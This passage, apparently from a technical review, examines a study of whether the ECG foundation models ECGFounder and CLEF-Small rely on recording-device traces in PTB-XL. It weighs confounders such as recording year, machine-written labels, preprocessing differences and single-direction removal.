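Mussabayeva and colleagues tested how much differences in recording period and patients between devices matter by training heads on age, sex and recording year, without any ECG. These heads had a G of 0.061, well above ECGFounder's 0.023 and about equal to CLEF-Small's 0.060. The main result therefore cannot show that either model relies on traces the hardware leaves in the ECG.

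The team then kept only the 7,324 ECGs dated from 1990 to 1999, a period that both devices shared.

| Input to the heads | G, all ECGs | G, shared years |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and year | 0.061 | about 0.010 |
| ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.050 |

Age, sex and year explain little of CLEF-Small's vulnerability within the shared years. ECGFounder's vulnerability exceeds what these three variables explain by only 0.004, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.007. The evidence that the model uses something else in the signal is therefore much stronger for CLEF-Small than for ECGFounder.

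The recording year is only approximate, however, because Wagner and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. The last recordings were made in June 1996, so a date in 1999 must result from that shift. Results from heads that receive the altered year probably understate how much the true date could explain, and choosing a shared period by altered dates does not fully match the two devices in time.

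The diagnoses may also depend on the device. According to Wagner and colleagues, the ECG machine wrote the first report for 31.2% of the recordings, and this share rose towards the end of the collection period. They could not confirm that a person had checked the diagnoses for 26.3% of PTB-XL, or about 5,740 ECGs. In the device audit, 3,147 of the 8,888 recordings had a confirmed human check, which leaves 5,741 without one. If both studies use the same marker for human checks, nearly all of PTB-XL's unconfirmed diagnoses come from these two devices at this site.

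A head could then gain from recognising the device because a machine's program and a cardiologist label different ECGs as normal. On the recordings with a confirmed human check, G fell to 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small, both below the 0.01 that the team required for reliance. The team treats these figures only as a sensitivity check because some combinations of device and diagnosis had as few as seven test ECGs. The figures are still consistent with the heads having partly learned how each device's recordings were labelled.

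Differences in how the signals were prepared also add some doubt. Li and colleagues filtered ECGFounder's training recordings to about 0.5–50 hertz and removed mains hum. Mussabayeva and colleagues describe normalising each recording when they tested ECGFounder but do not mention these filters. If they did not apply the filters, the encoder received high-frequency noise that its usual preparation would have removed, which could have made the device easier to recognise. For CLEF-Small, Mussabayeva and colleagues used one scale for all recordings, whereas Shu and colleagues had normalised each one separately. A common scale preserves differences in overall voltage, which electrode placement and body build affect.

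### From the reversal to another hospital

The reversed test represents a hospital where the device that had recorded mostly normal ECGs now records mostly abnormal ones. Mussabayeva and colleagues present it as a controlled stress test and do not claim that such a change has happened anywhere. A more ordinary change would be to a hospital where device and diagnosis are unrelated, which the independent column estimates. In that column, the exposed head scored 0.004 below the control head for ECGFounder and 0.011 below it for CLEF-Small. The reliance is measurable, but it would reduce accuracy only slightly at such a hospital.

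Even this estimate comes from the same site and the same two devices. The audit has no data from an outside hospital, so it cannot show that reliance on the device explains a loss of accuracy there. A third device might also produce embeddings unlike those of either machine, as Brazilian ECGs did for the heads trained in Boston. Reweighting recordings from the original two devices cannot reproduce such embeddings.

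The method removes only one linear direction. A newly trained probe could still identify the device among recordings with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.59 for ECGFounder and 0.83 for CLEF-Small. Mussabayeva and colleagues intended to keep some of this information because part of it describes the patients. But a new head could learn to use what remains, and a nonlinear head might find information that a linear probe misses. Domain-adversarial training can also remove nonlinear traces, but it requires retraining the encoder. The team suggests that removing several directions might better separate the device from the disease in CLEF-Small, but did not test this.

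Comparing repeat ECGs from patients who changed machines with those from patients who stayed on one would more directly separate the effect of the device from differences between patients. PTB-XL has 2,127 patients with more than one ECG, but the team did not make this comparison.
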